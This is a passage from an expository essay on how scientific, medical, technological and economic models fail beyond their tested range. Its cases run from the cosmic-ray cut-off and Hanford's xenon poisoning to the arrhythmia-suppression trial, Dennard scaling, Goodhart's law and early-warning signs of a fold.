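In 1970, four years before two teams discovered the J/ψ, Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani argued that a fourth quark, charm, should exist because it would explain why certain particle decays were so rare. Their theory specified the quark's charge, and therefore the height of the step in R, but left the step's position much less certain. In 1973 Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa gave a reason to expect another pair of quarks, without predicting their masses, and the Υ was discovered in 1977. These arguments came from other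 measurements, which the missing quarks already affected, and not from errors in R.

### The cosmic-ray cut-off

Cosmic rays are particles, mostly atomic nuclei, that reach the Earth from space. The number that arrive falls steeply as their energy rises, and over limited ranges it follows a power law. The simple model extends this power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, to energies that nobody has measured. The model had small failures even before the cut-off. *The Pierre Auger Observatory* (2025), which covers results from a large detector array in Argentina, lists bends near 10^17, 10^18.7 and 10^19.1 electronvolts (eV).

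In 1966 Kenneth Greisen in the United States, and Georgiy Zatsepin and Vadim Kuzmin in the Soviet Union, predicted a much larger break. Astronomers had discovered the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, only the year before. A sufficiently energetic proton that hits one of its photons can create a particle called a pion and lose energy. For a head-on collision with a photon of energy ε, the proton needs an energy of at least m(2M + m)c⁴/4ε, where m and M are the masses of the pion and the proton. With a typical photon energy of 0.0006 eV, this comes to about 10^20 eV. Some of the photons have more energy, so the losses start at lower proton energies and the cut-off lies near 5 × 10^19 eV. The spread of photon energies also blurs the cut-off somewhat.

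A Japanese array reported in the 1990s that the cosmic-ray spectrum seemed to continue past the cut-off. In 2008 the HiRes detector in Utah and the Pierre Auger Observatory both reported a drop, and *The Energy Spectrum of Ultra-High Energy Cosmic Rays* (2025) calls it firmly established. The flux falls roughly as the third power of energy just below the cut-off and as the fifth power above it. Extending the earlier trend therefore gives a flux about 4 times too high at twice the cut-off energy and 9 times too high at three times. The error starts small because the flux is continuous at the cut-off, but it becomes large over an energy range much narrower than the several powers of ten over which observers had measured the spectrum.

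The drop occurs at the energy predicted in 1966, but physicists still dispute its cause. The main alternative explanation is that the objects that accelerate cosmic rays cannot give them any more energy. *Probing UHECR sources* (2025) reports that physicists long attributed the drop to collisions with the background radiation, but now think it more likely that the limits of the sources are at least partly responsible. The two explanations happen to put the cut-off at about the same energy.

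Much of the evidence concerns which nuclei reach Earth. The 1966 argument was about protons, but *Ultrahigh energy cosmic rays and neutrino flux models* (2025) puts them at less than 10% of the flux above 10^19.7 eV. *Energy evolution of cosmic-ray mass and intensity* (2025) finds that protons dominate around 10^18 eV, helium at about 10^19 eV, and carbon, nitrogen and oxygen at about 5 × 10^19 eV and above. We would expect this order if the sources are reaching the highest energies they can produce, because the maximum energy a nucleus can gain from magnetic acceleration is proportional to its charge, so protons reach their limit first. The order isn't decisive evidence, since heavier nuclei also lose energy to background radiation on their way to Earth. High-energy neutrinos could help settle the question, because protons should produce many more of them than heavier nuclei do when they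 collide with the background radiation.

The 1966 prediction put the break in the right place, so it succeeded as a forecast whichever explanation is right. But that success is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it first seems. The northern and southern observatories still disagree somewhat about the spectrum at the highest energies, so the shape of the drop is less certain than its existence.

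### The Hanford B reactor

The B reactor at Hanford, Washington, was the first full-scale reactor for making plutonium. Each fission of a uranium nucleus releases neutrons, and the chain reaction continues only if enough of them cause further fissions before something else absorbs them. The designers' simple model was a neutron budget. Physicists measured how strongly each material in the reactor absorbed neutrons and calculated how much fuel would make up for the losses. In *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, Bankoff (2004), who worked on the project, recalls that the calculation was nearly correct, although the measurements came from tests at or near zero power.

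The pilot reactor at Clinton, Tennessee, also ran well. It reached 500 kilowatts within days of starting in November 1943 and later ran at up to 4,000 kilowatts, according to the research volume of the official history (1946) by the Manhattan District, the Army organisation in charge of the project. Hanford's design power was 250 megawatts, about 60 times the pilot's highest power, according to ASCE's *Hanford B Reactor*.

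According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the B reactor ran without trouble for about three hours early on 27 September 1944, at a higher power than any previous chain reaction. Its power then began to fall, and by the evening the reaction had stopped. It started again some hours later. The cause was xenon-135, which forms from the decay of iodine-135, a fission product with a half-life of about 6.6 hours. The Manhattan District's operations volume describes xenon as absorbing neutrons about 70 times as strongly as any element known before, while its research volume gives a figure of about 1,000 times.

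Xenon is barely noticeable at low power because it absorbs only a small share of the neutrons. Let φ be the neutron flux, a measure of how many neutrons pass through the fuel each second. Once the amount of xenon, N, has settled down, production at the rate kφ balances decay at the rate λN plus destruction by neutron capture at the rate σφN, so N = kφ/(λ + σφ). The share of neutrons lost to xenon is proportional to σN, which equals kφ/(φ + λ/σ). This share grows in proportion to the flux at low flux and levels off at high flux.

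The xenon effect follows a Hill curve with a coefficient of 1, which has no sharp boundary. The failure looked sudden because engineers went from the pilot plant to a far more powerful reactor in one step, and because the xenon took hours to build up. Once the power started to fall, the iodine already in the fuel kept turning into xenon while fewer neutrons remained to destroy it, so the power fell further.

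Low power is only part of the explanation. With 901 of its tubes loaded, the B reactor could sustain only about 3 megawatts, less than the pilot plant had reached. A likely reason is that the pilot plant had spare fuel, so its operators could offset a small loss of neutrons by adjusting the control rods, without noticing a fault. At Hanford, the first loading was only slightly above the minimum, so even a modest loss was enough to stop the reaction. Physicists predicted that the same reactor would run at more than 200 megawatts with all 2,004 tubes loaded, and the Manhattan District describes their predictions as remarkably accurate.

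The designers had expected this general kind of trouble. According to the official history, researchers recognised early on that fission products might be serious neutron absorbers, and Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure* credits the physicist John Wheeler with a warning. At Clinton, researchers exposed two known absorbers, samarium and gadolinium, inside the reactor and concluded that neither would cause serious difficulty at Hanford. They were right about those two elements, but their conclusion did not cover an absorber that nobody had thought to test.

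Spare fuel channels saved the project. Bankoff puts the calculated minimum at about 1,500 channels and says that DuPont, the chemical company that designed the reactor, added a third more. His figure probably refers to operation at high power, since according to the official history, the reaction ran with 901. Atomic Archive reports that some scientists complained that DuPont was too cautious. According to the dates on Hanford Site's *B Reactor* page, the reactor reached full power in February 1945.

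### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was 15 megatons, equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT and between two and three times the prediction. The Los Alamos National Laboratory gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the popular explanation of Bravo's extra energy false. According to that explanation, the designers assumed that one isotope in the fuel, lithium-7, would hardly react, and its unexpected reactions supplied the extra energy. This would make Bravo an ideal example of an omitted mechanism that suddenly begins to operate. But modern calculations at Los Alamos, where Bates and Chadwick work, show that lithium-7 did not contribute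 very significantly to the yield. At their request, a colleague at the Livermore laboratory repeated the work with different computer programs and got similar results.

They also show why the story was easy to believe. Los Alamos scientists knew little about the relevant reaction before the test, and their estimate of its strength rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. People could naturally have connected this correction with the test's surprising result a few months earlier. Outsiders cannot check the detailed calculations, which are in an internal Los Alamos report, but agreement between two laboratories is much better evidence than a story that authors have repeated from one another. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other shortcoming in the original calculations and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

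The official history also suggests that the result was not a complete surprise. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that the scientists in charge of the test had asked the designers for an upper limit as well as a best estimate. The limit they received, in a message of 18 February 1954, allowed for a yield as large as the one that occurred. The task force used the maximum yield to plan protection for people and the most probable yield to plan protection for equipment. Its scientific commander, William Ogle, went further and set the distances for aircraft using his own limit, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

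The fallout still reached inhabited islands, where it overexposed about 665 people to radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that even the expected yield would have contaminated the islands, because a later 7-megaton test produced a cloud nearly as large. They wrote for the institutions that inherited responsibility for the test, so their defence of its planning may warrant some caution. The message of 18 February is firmer evidence because it predates the explosion.

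Bravo is a poor example of a regime boundary. The device used a new kind of fuel, so the calculation had no long record of success, and nobody has identified a new mechanism that began to operate. A calculation that was wrong from the start would explain the facts equally well.

### Sorting the cases

| Case | Form of failure | Where it happens | Size of the error | Warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
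| Newtonian mechanics | Added term that grows as a power | No boundary | 0.5% at a tenth of light speed | Discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, unexplained for 56 years |
| Pipe flow | Jump to a second state | Re of about 2,040 to 2,600, higher if undisturbed | Friction 2.5 times the prediction at Re = 4,000 | None from theory |
| Electron–positron collisions | Threshold | About 3.7 and 10.6 GeV | 40% too low, then 9% | Charm predicted, with its charge; bottom expected, mass unknown |
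| Cosmic rays | Steeper slope | About 5 × 10^19 eV | About 4 times too high at twice that energy | Position predicted in 1966, cause still disputed |
| Hanford B reactor | Gradual curve crossed in one large step | Depends on spare fuel | Reaction stopped within a day | General danger foreseen, but not xenon or its strength |
| Castle Bravo | Unknown | None identified | Yield 2 to 3 times the prediction | Upper limit covered the result |

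Whether anyone could have foreseen a model's failure is a separate question from how abrupt the failure was. Physicists expected the change from charm, one of the sharpest in the table, but xenon surprised the Hanford engineers even though its curve is one of the most gradual. In the cases with good warning, the warning came from knowledge of the other mechanism, such as the density and energy of background photons, or the effect of a missing quark on rare decays. Improving the fit of the old model would not have provided that knowledge. For example, more measurements of R at 2 GeV would have revealed almost nothing about charm.

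Of these cases, xenon comes closest to having given advance warning. The effect was already present at the Clinton reactor, though small, and a careful comparison of control-rod positions over the first days of a steady run might have revealed it. Laminar pipe flow gives no such warning, because without disturbances the friction factor follows 64/Re just as well at a Reynolds number of 2,500 as at 500.

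When the people in charge could not predict the mechanism, they sometimes protected themselves with a margin. DuPont included extra tubes before anyone knew about xenon poisoning, and Ogle's aircraft distances allowed for a yield above 15 megatons even though the best estimate was less than half of that. They could take these precautions without knowing what would go wrong, but they had to decide how large an error to allow for.

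## Cases from medicine, technology and economics, and how common sudden breaks are

In most of the physics cases, physicists could eventually write an equation for the missing mechanism. This is less common in medicine and economics, where researchers may still disagree about the mechanism decades after a model fails. Paracetamol poisoning is one of the better understood cases.

### Paracetamol

Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) is generally very safe at recommended doses, but extrapolating from that record could lead someone to underestimate the risk of taking a few times the usual dose.

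*Acute paracetamol poisonings received at the Oran University Hospital* reports that the liver inactivates most of a normal dose by attaching glucuronide, a sugar derivative, to 52–57% of it and sulfate to another 30–44%. Enzymes turn the remaining 5–10% into a reactive by-product called NAPQI. Glutathione, a small molecule stored in the liver, binds to the NAPQI and neutralises it.

*Role of Mitochondrial Iron Uptake in Acetaminophen Hepatotoxicity* explains that in an overdose the two safe routes reach their capacity, so a larger share of the drug becomes NAPQI. The NAPQI uses up glutathione faster than the liver can replace it, and the surplus damages liver cells. In an example with invented numbers and arbitrary units, the safe routes take 90% of a dose until they reach their limit of 9 units, the rest becomes NAPQI, and the glutathione store can neutralise 1.5 units of it.

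| Dose | By-product formed | Glutathione left | By-product not neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 67% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 33% | 0 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 0% | 1.5 |
| 14 | 5.0 | 0% | 3.5 |

A researcher who tested doses up to 10 and looked only for liver damage would find none, and could not tell from the results that the threshold is 10.5. Measuring glutathione as well would show that two-thirds of it had gone.

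In real livers, higher doses of acetaminophen deplete glutathione by as much as 80–90%, according to the review *Interaction between Per- and Polyfluorinated Substances (PFAS) and Acetaminophen in Disease Exacerbation*. This figure, which the review takes from earlier research, describes how far the store can fall and is not a measured threshold for injury. Researchers disagree about whether the damage starts when NAPQI binds to proteins or with the oxidative stress that follows the loss of glutathione. *Mitochondrial dysfunction as a mechanism of drug-induced hepatotoxicity* emphasizes binding to proteins in the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. On either account, the serious harm begins after the store has run down. Doctors treat overdoses with acetylcysteine, which the liver uses to make more glutathione.

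Paracetamol's margin of safety is narrower than its reputation suggests. The recommended maximum is 4 g a day, and figures in *Liver disorders and phytotherapy* imply that a single dose may become dangerous at about two to three times that amount. The dangerous dose varies from person to person. Up to half of US cases of paracetamol liver injury are unintentional, and some people exceed the maximum because they don't realise their cold remedy also contains the drug.

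### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce premature beats. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats, believing this would also prevent deaths. They were using premature beats as a proxy for their target, survival.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this belief with three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), it recruited patients who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs. The drugs suppressed premature beats in 1,727 of the 2,309 recruits, and only these patients were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. The proxy had therefore already improved in everyone in the comparison.

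The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide after an average of 10 months because too many patients were dying. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991) gives the final count for these two drugs.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

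The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were equally common in both groups, so they did not reveal the danger. Without a placebo group, a doctor would have seen patients with steadier heartbeats and had little reason to suspect the drug when one of them died.

The investigators reported in 1991 that they did not know why the drugs killed people. In *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995) proposed that the drugs were dangerous when part of the heart muscle ran short of blood (ischaemia). Within a year, about 21% of each group had an event of the kind that ischaemia might cause, but 55 of these events were fatal in the drug group, compared with 17 in the placebo group. The drugs apparently did not cause more of these events, but made them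 much harder to survive.

Encainide and flecainide block the sodium channels that carry electrical signals through the heart. This suppresses premature beats but also slows the signals. In heart muscle that already conducts slowly because it lacks blood, a slower signal can circle back and set off a fatal rhythm. *Mechanism of lethal proarrhythmia observed in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Packer, Munger and colleagues, 1997) also lists altered conduction in such tissue as part of the explanation. A count of premature beats doesn't show that the drugs slow the signals.

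Experiments on dogs suggest that a safe dose of flecainide can suddenly become dangerous. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reports that the concentration producing half the drug's maximum effect in provoking arrhythmia was 17 micromoles per litre in dogs with healed heart damage, but only 0.75 in dogs with acute ischaemia. Concentrations in patients are normally between 0.5 and 1.7. If a blocked artery lowered the threshold for arrhythmia, a patient on a constant dose could therefore be far below it one day and above it the next.

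This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. *Ischemia-Related Subcellular Redistribution of Sodium Channels Enhances the Proarrhythmic Effect* describes a continuing dispute over whether the drugs did harm by disturbing the heart's rhythm, weakening its contractions, or both. Eleven patients on the drugs and three on placebo died from repeat heart attacks with shock, which fits weaker contractions.

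The trial continued with moricizine, and its organisers changed the entry rules to enrol patients at higher risk (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). They stopped that part early too, after an excess of deaths in the first two weeks of treatment. Doctors may since have overcorrected, though a claim about where a model fails needs evidence as much as a claim about where it works. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that they wrongly extended the result from heart-attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions.

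### Processor clock speeds

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published a rule for shrinking transistors. If designers divide a transistor's dimensions and its voltage V by the same factor k, and adjust the chemistry of the silicon to match, its capacitance C also falls by a factor of k and it can switch k times as often. The power it uses for switching is proportional to CV²f, where f is the switching frequency, so the power is multiplied by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k². Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the heat per square millimetre stays the same. With k = 1.4, each generation of chips could have about twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast, with no extra heat.

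Intel's fastest desktop processor went from 66 MHz in 1993 to about 3 GHz in late 2002. Dennard's rule accounts for only part of this increase. Engineers also divided the work into shorter steps, and they lowered the voltage more slowly than the rule prescribed, so chips were already getting hotter.

Dennard's rule covers only the power used for switching. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and this leakage grows roughly tenfold for every 0.1 volt reduction in the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. This ratio depends on temperature and doesn't improve as transistors shrink. But designers had to keep lowering the threshold to keep chips fast at lower voltages.

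Suppose leakage is 0.0001% of the switching power at a threshold of 0.7 volts, and each generation cuts the threshold by about 30%. Over the next four generations, leakage rises to 0.01%, 0.3%, 3% and 18%. An engineer could ignore it up to the 0.3% level, but two generations later it would be a serious problem. A second leak grew in a similar way, as electrons tunnelled through insulating layers that had become only a few atoms thick.

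By about 2004, leakage made up a large part of the power used by the newest chips. Designers could no longer lower the threshold voltage much, so they could not lower the operating voltage much either, and any increase in clock speed meant more heat.

The 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the industry's joint forecast, projected that clock speeds would reach 4.0 GHz in 2004, 6.7 GHz in 2007 and 11.5 GHz in 2010. Intel reached 3.8 GHz in November 2004, just after cancelling a 4 GHz version, and its desktop processors were still below 4 GHz in 2010. The forecast was about 5% too high for 2004 and about three times the actual speed for 2010. However, the roadmap was only partly a prediction, because it also listed what engineers would have to achieve to stay on the historical trend.

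Specialists knew about the mechanism long before this. Dennard and his colleagues noted in their 1974 paper that the leakage would not scale with everything else. In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned that, on existing trends, processors would soon produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor. But the roadmap still projected years of rapid growth. The number of transistors on a chip kept rising after 2004, because shrinking a transistor does not require lowering its voltage.

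### Goodhart's original case

In the 1960s British economists estimated equations for the demand for money, which used incomes and interest rates to predict how much money people and firms would hold. The equations fitted the data well enough that officials believed they could control the growth of money by changing interest rates. In September 1971 a reform called Competition and Credit Control removed the limits on bank lending and ended the banks' agreement on the interest rates they paid to depositors. The broad money supply then grew by about a quarter in each of the next two years, much faster than the equations predicted.

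A common explanation is that the equations left out the interest rate on deposits. Depositors respond to the gap between this rate, d, and the rate available elsewhere, r. Suppose money holdings fall by 2% for each percentage point of r − d. If the banks hold d steady, a rise in r from 5% to 8% cuts holdings by 6%, and an equation containing only r predicts this correctly. If the banks compete for deposits and also raise d by 3 points, holdings don't fall. After 1971 banks did compete, and at times a firm could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another. In Haavelmo's terms, the deposit rate had a large potential influence all along, but the agreement between the banks had limited its factual influence.

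Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". People now usually quote this as a warning about targets. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, describes Goodhart's original point more narrowly, as saying that inferences about a system break down when its rules change. This reading fits the events of 1971 better, because the equations failed after the rules for banks changed but before Britain adopted formal targets for money growth.

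### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas gave a general argument for expecting this kind of failure. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, quotes the central passage, which amounts to the following:

1. The equations of an economic model describe the decision rules that people follow, and these rules are the best ones for their circumstances.
2. The best rule changes when there is a change in how the things that matter to the decision, such as taxes or prices, behave over time.
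3. A change of policy alters how some of those things behave.
4. Therefore, any change of policy will alter the equations.

For example, suppose most of the income rises in the historical records were permanent, and households spent 90% of them. An equation fitted to these records predicts that a one-off tax rebate of £1,000 will raise a household's spending by £900 that year. But if the household knows the rebate will not be repeated and spreads it over twenty years, its spending that year rises by only about £50. The prediction is wrong because the equation was fitted mostly to permanent income rises, while the rebate is temporary.

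The argument is a special case of Haavelmo's point about autonomy, with people's expectations as the mechanism that the equations leave out. It is valid, but the size of the change in the equations has to be measured, because people may not notice a new policy, or may find that their old habits still work nearly as well.

American economic growth became much steadier after the mid-1980s, and a prominent explanation was that the central bank had begun to respond more strongly to inflation. Stock (2004), in *Structural Stability and Models of the Business Cycle*, describes how he and Mark Watson tested this by using four economic models to simulate the 1990s with the monetary policy of the 1970s. They estimated that the change of policy accounted for at most 26% of the fall in volatility, and in one estimate it made growth slightly less steady. This suggests that even a large change of policy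 can have a modest effect on the economy. The evidence is somewhat circular, though, because at least one of the models was of a type open to Lucas's objection that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

Lucas's argument also encouraged economists to build models from people's goals and constraints instead of their past behaviour. Stock agreed that the way people make decisions is more likely to stay the same when policy changes than the decisions themselves. But these models usually assume a single representative household that behaves rationally, and he considered it an open empirical question whether these simplifications would make the models unstable too.

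### How often economic relations change

Stock also compares how well several indicators predicted American economic growth a year ahead in two periods. In 1971–1984, a model using the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates had about half the mean squared error of a benchmark that used only past growth. In 1985–1999, its mean squared error was two and a half times the benchmark's. Five of the six indicators he lists went from better than the benchmark to worse, and the sixth, house prices, did the reverse. Part of the decline may be because growth was steadier in the second period, and so easier to predict from past growth alone.

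These indicators could have been unlucky examples. To find out how common such changes are, Stock and Watson tested 76 monthly US series from 1959 to 1993 in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations* (1994, published as an article in 1996). They chose the series by judgement to represent the main types of data that forecasters use. They also tested all 5,700 ordered pairs of series, using the past of one to help predict the other.

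The results depend on the test. A test for a single break at an unknown date rejected stability in 50% of the individual series, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A test for gradually wandering coefficients rejected it in 20%. A version of that test that allows for changing volatility rejected it in only 5%, although Stock and Watson think this version may be too weak to detect real changes. The single-break test rejected stability in 60% of the pairs, compared with 10% expected by chance. The estimated break dates cluster around 1974–75 and 1980–81.

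A model can still be useful after a test rejects its stability. Stock and Watson fitted a model to each series with data up to 1978, and compared its later forecasts with those of a model refitted every month. In the worst of the 76 cases, the old model's mean squared error was about 16% higher, so its typical error was about 8% larger. However, this comparison measures only how much refitting helps, and a break can hurt both models. Models designed to follow changing coefficients were often no better than simple refitting. For pairs of series, though, models with fixed coefficients occasionally performed very badly.

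Rossi's survey similarly distinguishes between a break in a model's coefficients and a worsening of its forecasts, since either can happen without the other. A break barely affects the forecasts if the coefficient belongs to a variable that hardly moves. Forecasts can also get worse while every coefficient stays the same, if larger shocks hit the economy.

These figures suggest a rough estimate of how likely an economic relation is to change if nothing else is known about it. If 10% of stable pairs fail the test by chance and every unstable pair fails it, a failure rate of 60% means that about 56% of the pairs really changed over the 35 years. At a constant rate, this is about a 20% chance of a change per decade. The true rate could be higher, because the test misses some changes, or lower outside periods such as the 1970s. The 5,700 pairs are also far from independent, because they reuse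 the same 76 series. Many of the changes would be too small or gradual to count as sudden failures.

### How often technological trends jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate arrived at once. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in 5 years, that would be 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years.

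The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found a jump equal to at least ten years of progress in 20 trends, and to at least a hundred years in 15. In 12 trends, or 32%, a jump of at least a hundred years also stood out clearly from a well-established earlier trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit of weight.

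The 32% figure is probably much too high for an ordinary trend. AI Impacts (2019) began with technologies that its researchers or other people already suspected of sudden jumps, and acknowledges that it had no formal procedure for selecting them. It therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the figure to 8%.

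The size of a jump also depends on which curve analysts fit to the earlier trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships shows eleven jumps of ten years or more if they fit a linear or exponential curve, but none if they fit a hyperbolic curve, which gets steeper faster than an exponential one. Measuring jumps in years also makes them look larger when earlier progress was very slow.

AI Impacts counted only progress far above the trend, so its totals would omit a trend that stalls, as clock speeds did. A change in the rate of progress may not count either. The group recorded a 1956 flight that broke the airspeed record as a jump of only 19 years of progress at the previous rate, but the record's average growth then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour per year.

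The trends AI Impacts studied averaged 0.001 large, clear jumps per year, or about a 1% chance of one per decade. Of the new data points, 1.4% were such jumps, which implies about a 13% chance of at least one in ten new points. The yearly rate is better for forecasting the next decade, and the rate per data point is better for forecasting the next few records. Both figures are probably too high for a typical trend because of the way AI Impacts chose its cases.

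Knowing even roughly what a series measures should change these estimates. In Stock and Watson's data, the single-break test rejected stability for every interest-rate and inflation series, but for none of the four government finance series.

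## Methods for foreseeing and detecting a breakdown

Base rates are most useful when nobody knows what a model has left out. If researchers can identify the missing mechanism, they can often calculate where it will start to matter without running tests under those conditions.

### Limits calculated from theory

The usual method is to calculate the ratio of the omitted effect to the effects that the model includes. This ratio is a dimensionless number, such as the v²/c² in the error of Newton's momentum formula or the Reynolds number.

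The Knudsen number, for example, can forecast when the standard equations for airflow will fail. These equations treat air as a continuous fluid, although it consists of molecules that travel about 70 nanometres between collisions at sea level. The Knudsen number is this distance divided by the size of the object. It is about 0.000007 for a tube 1 cm wide and 0.7 for a channel 100 nanometres wide. Engineers start to distrust the equations somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, so an engineer who has only worked with tubes can tell that the equations will fail in the channel.

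A dimensionless number usually shows only roughly where a model will break down. The definition of the Reynolds number gives no reason to expect turbulence in a pipe to first persist at about 2,040 rather than at 20 or 20,000. Using a dimensionless number also requires knowing something about the omitted mechanism. The designers of the Hanford reactor could easily have calculated the share of neutrons lost to xenon if they had known how strongly xenon absorbs them.

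Physicists have a version of the method that needs less knowledge. An effective theory leaves out everything that happens above a certain energy, called the cut-off, and represents its influence at lower energies by a series of correction terms. Engineers do something similar when they design a bridge from the measured stiffness of steel, without using quantum gravity (Manohar, 2018, *Introduction to Effective Field Theories*). Each term is smaller than the previous one by a factor δ, which is usually the energy of the process divided by the cut-off. A calculation that keeps terms up to δⁿ has an error of about δⁿ⁺¹. If n is 1, the error is about 1% at a tenth of the cut-off and 25% at half of it.

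Most simple models are not part of such a series. Manohar's example is an early quark model that describes the properties of hadrons to within about 25%. Because it is not the first term of a series, physicists can't systematically improve it or calculate how its error will grow.

### Fermi's theory of the weak force

Enrico Fermi's 1933 theory of beta decay, a form of radioactivity, treats the four particles involved as meeting at a single point. One measured constant, G_F, sets the strength of the interaction. A particle called the W boson carries the force over a very short distance, but physicists used Fermi's theory successfully for decades before anyone found the W.

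Willenbrock (1996), in *Higgs Physics*, shows how the units of the Fermi constant, G_F, limit the energies at which Fermi theory can make predictions. The theory calculates an amplitude, a number without units whose square gives the probability of a process. G_F is about 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV squared, so the first term of the amplitude must be proportional to G_F·E², where E is the energy. The next term is proportional to G_F²·E⁴, and so on, and experimenters have to measure the coefficients of the later terms. At 1 GeV, G_F·E² is about 0.00001 and the later terms hardly matter. As E approaches 1/√G_F, or about 290 GeV, all the terms become equally important. A prediction would then require infinitely many measurements, so the theory is no longer useful.

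A related argument uses the fact that probabilities cannot exceed 1, which limits the relevant part of the amplitude to 1/2. The first term would greatly exceed this limit at energies much above (√2·π/G_F)^½, or about 600 GeV. *Resurrecting the Standard Model Effective Field Theory interferences at colliders* (2025) gives 875 GeV, which is higher by a factor of about √2, as doubling the permitted amplitude would produce. According to *Probing New Physics*, estimates of about 300 and 600 GeV motivated physicists to build the colliders that produced the W and a related particle, the Z.

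Fermi's theory fails well below these energies because the W has a mass of only about 80 GeV. In Willenbrock's simplified formula for the exchange of a W, Fermi's amplitude is too small by the fraction E²/M², where M is the mass of the W. The error is about 2 parts in a million at the energy of a decaying muon, 1% at 8 GeV, 10% at 25 GeV and 50% at 57 GeV. Near 80 GeV a collision can produce a W, which makes the reaction far more probable than Fermi's theory predicts. The 600 GeV figure was therefore an upper limit on where the theory could fail, and did not show that the theory was accurate below that energy.

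The weaker the interaction, the further below the limit a theory fails. The W appears far below the limit because it couples weakly to other particles. For pions, which interact strongly, Willenbrock's version of the argument gives a limit of 450 MeV, and new particles do start to appear at about that energy.

He also applied the argument to a question that was still open in 1996. He calculated that without the Higgs boson or some substitute, the theory of the weak force would stop giving predictions for collisions between W bosons at about 1,200 GeV. This calculation relied on a rule about probabilities that no theory can break. The Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs in 2012, at 125 GeV. He also expected further new physics by about 3,000 GeV, because otherwise two large quantities would have to cancel almost exactly. That prediction relied instead on a judgement that such a coincidence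 was too unlikely to accept. The collider had found no confirmed sign of this new physics by 2025.

Precise measurements at low energy can sometimes lower the upper limit on the energy at which a theory fails. *From Many Models to ONE THEORY* (2025) describes an estimate based on how much the weak force should shift quantities such as nuclear energy levels. The estimate put the cut-off so low that experimenters should already have seen Fermi's theory fail. In 1970, physicists used similar reasoning to argue for the charm quark from the rarity of certain decays.

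Doctors and economists rarely have anything equivalent to G_F. For example, the units of a money-demand equation do not imply an interest rate at which the equation must fail. For systems without a good theory, researchers have looked for warning signs in the data.

### Slower recovery near a fold

The best-known warning applies to a system that is approaching a fold, where its stable state disappears. In the fold equation, dx/dt = μ − x², the stable state is x = √μ. Suppose a small disturbance u moves the system to x = √μ + u. Substituting this into the equation gives

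du/dt = μ − (√μ + u)² = −2√μ·u − u².

When u is small, u² is negligible, so the disturbance shrinks in proportion to e^(−2√μ·t). The recovery rate, 2√μ, falls to zero as μ does, which researchers call critical slowing down.

Researchers usually can't disturb a system on purpose and time its recovery, but random disturbances happen anyway. If these have a constant strength σ, the variance of x near the stable state settles at σ² divided by twice the recovery rate, or σ²/(4√μ). Slow recovery raises the variance because the effects of old disturbances remain when new ones arrive. It also makes successive measurements more alike. The correlation between measurements one time unit apart, called the autocorrelation, is e^(−2√μ). The following figures use σ = 0.05.

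| μ | Recovery rate | Standard deviation of x | Autocorrelation | Distance to the unstable state, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.14 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.035 | 0.37 | 28 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.056 | 0.67 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.079 | 0.82 | 2.5 |

By the last row, an ordinary fluctuation could push the system past the unstable state, so a useful warning must come earlier. But detecting the change in autocorrelation takes a lot of data. With 25 measurements each at μ = 0.25 and μ = 0.04, the difference between the two autocorrelations would be only slightly larger than its standard error. With 100 measurements at each value, or 200 years of records if the measurements are annual, it would be about 2.5 times its standard error.

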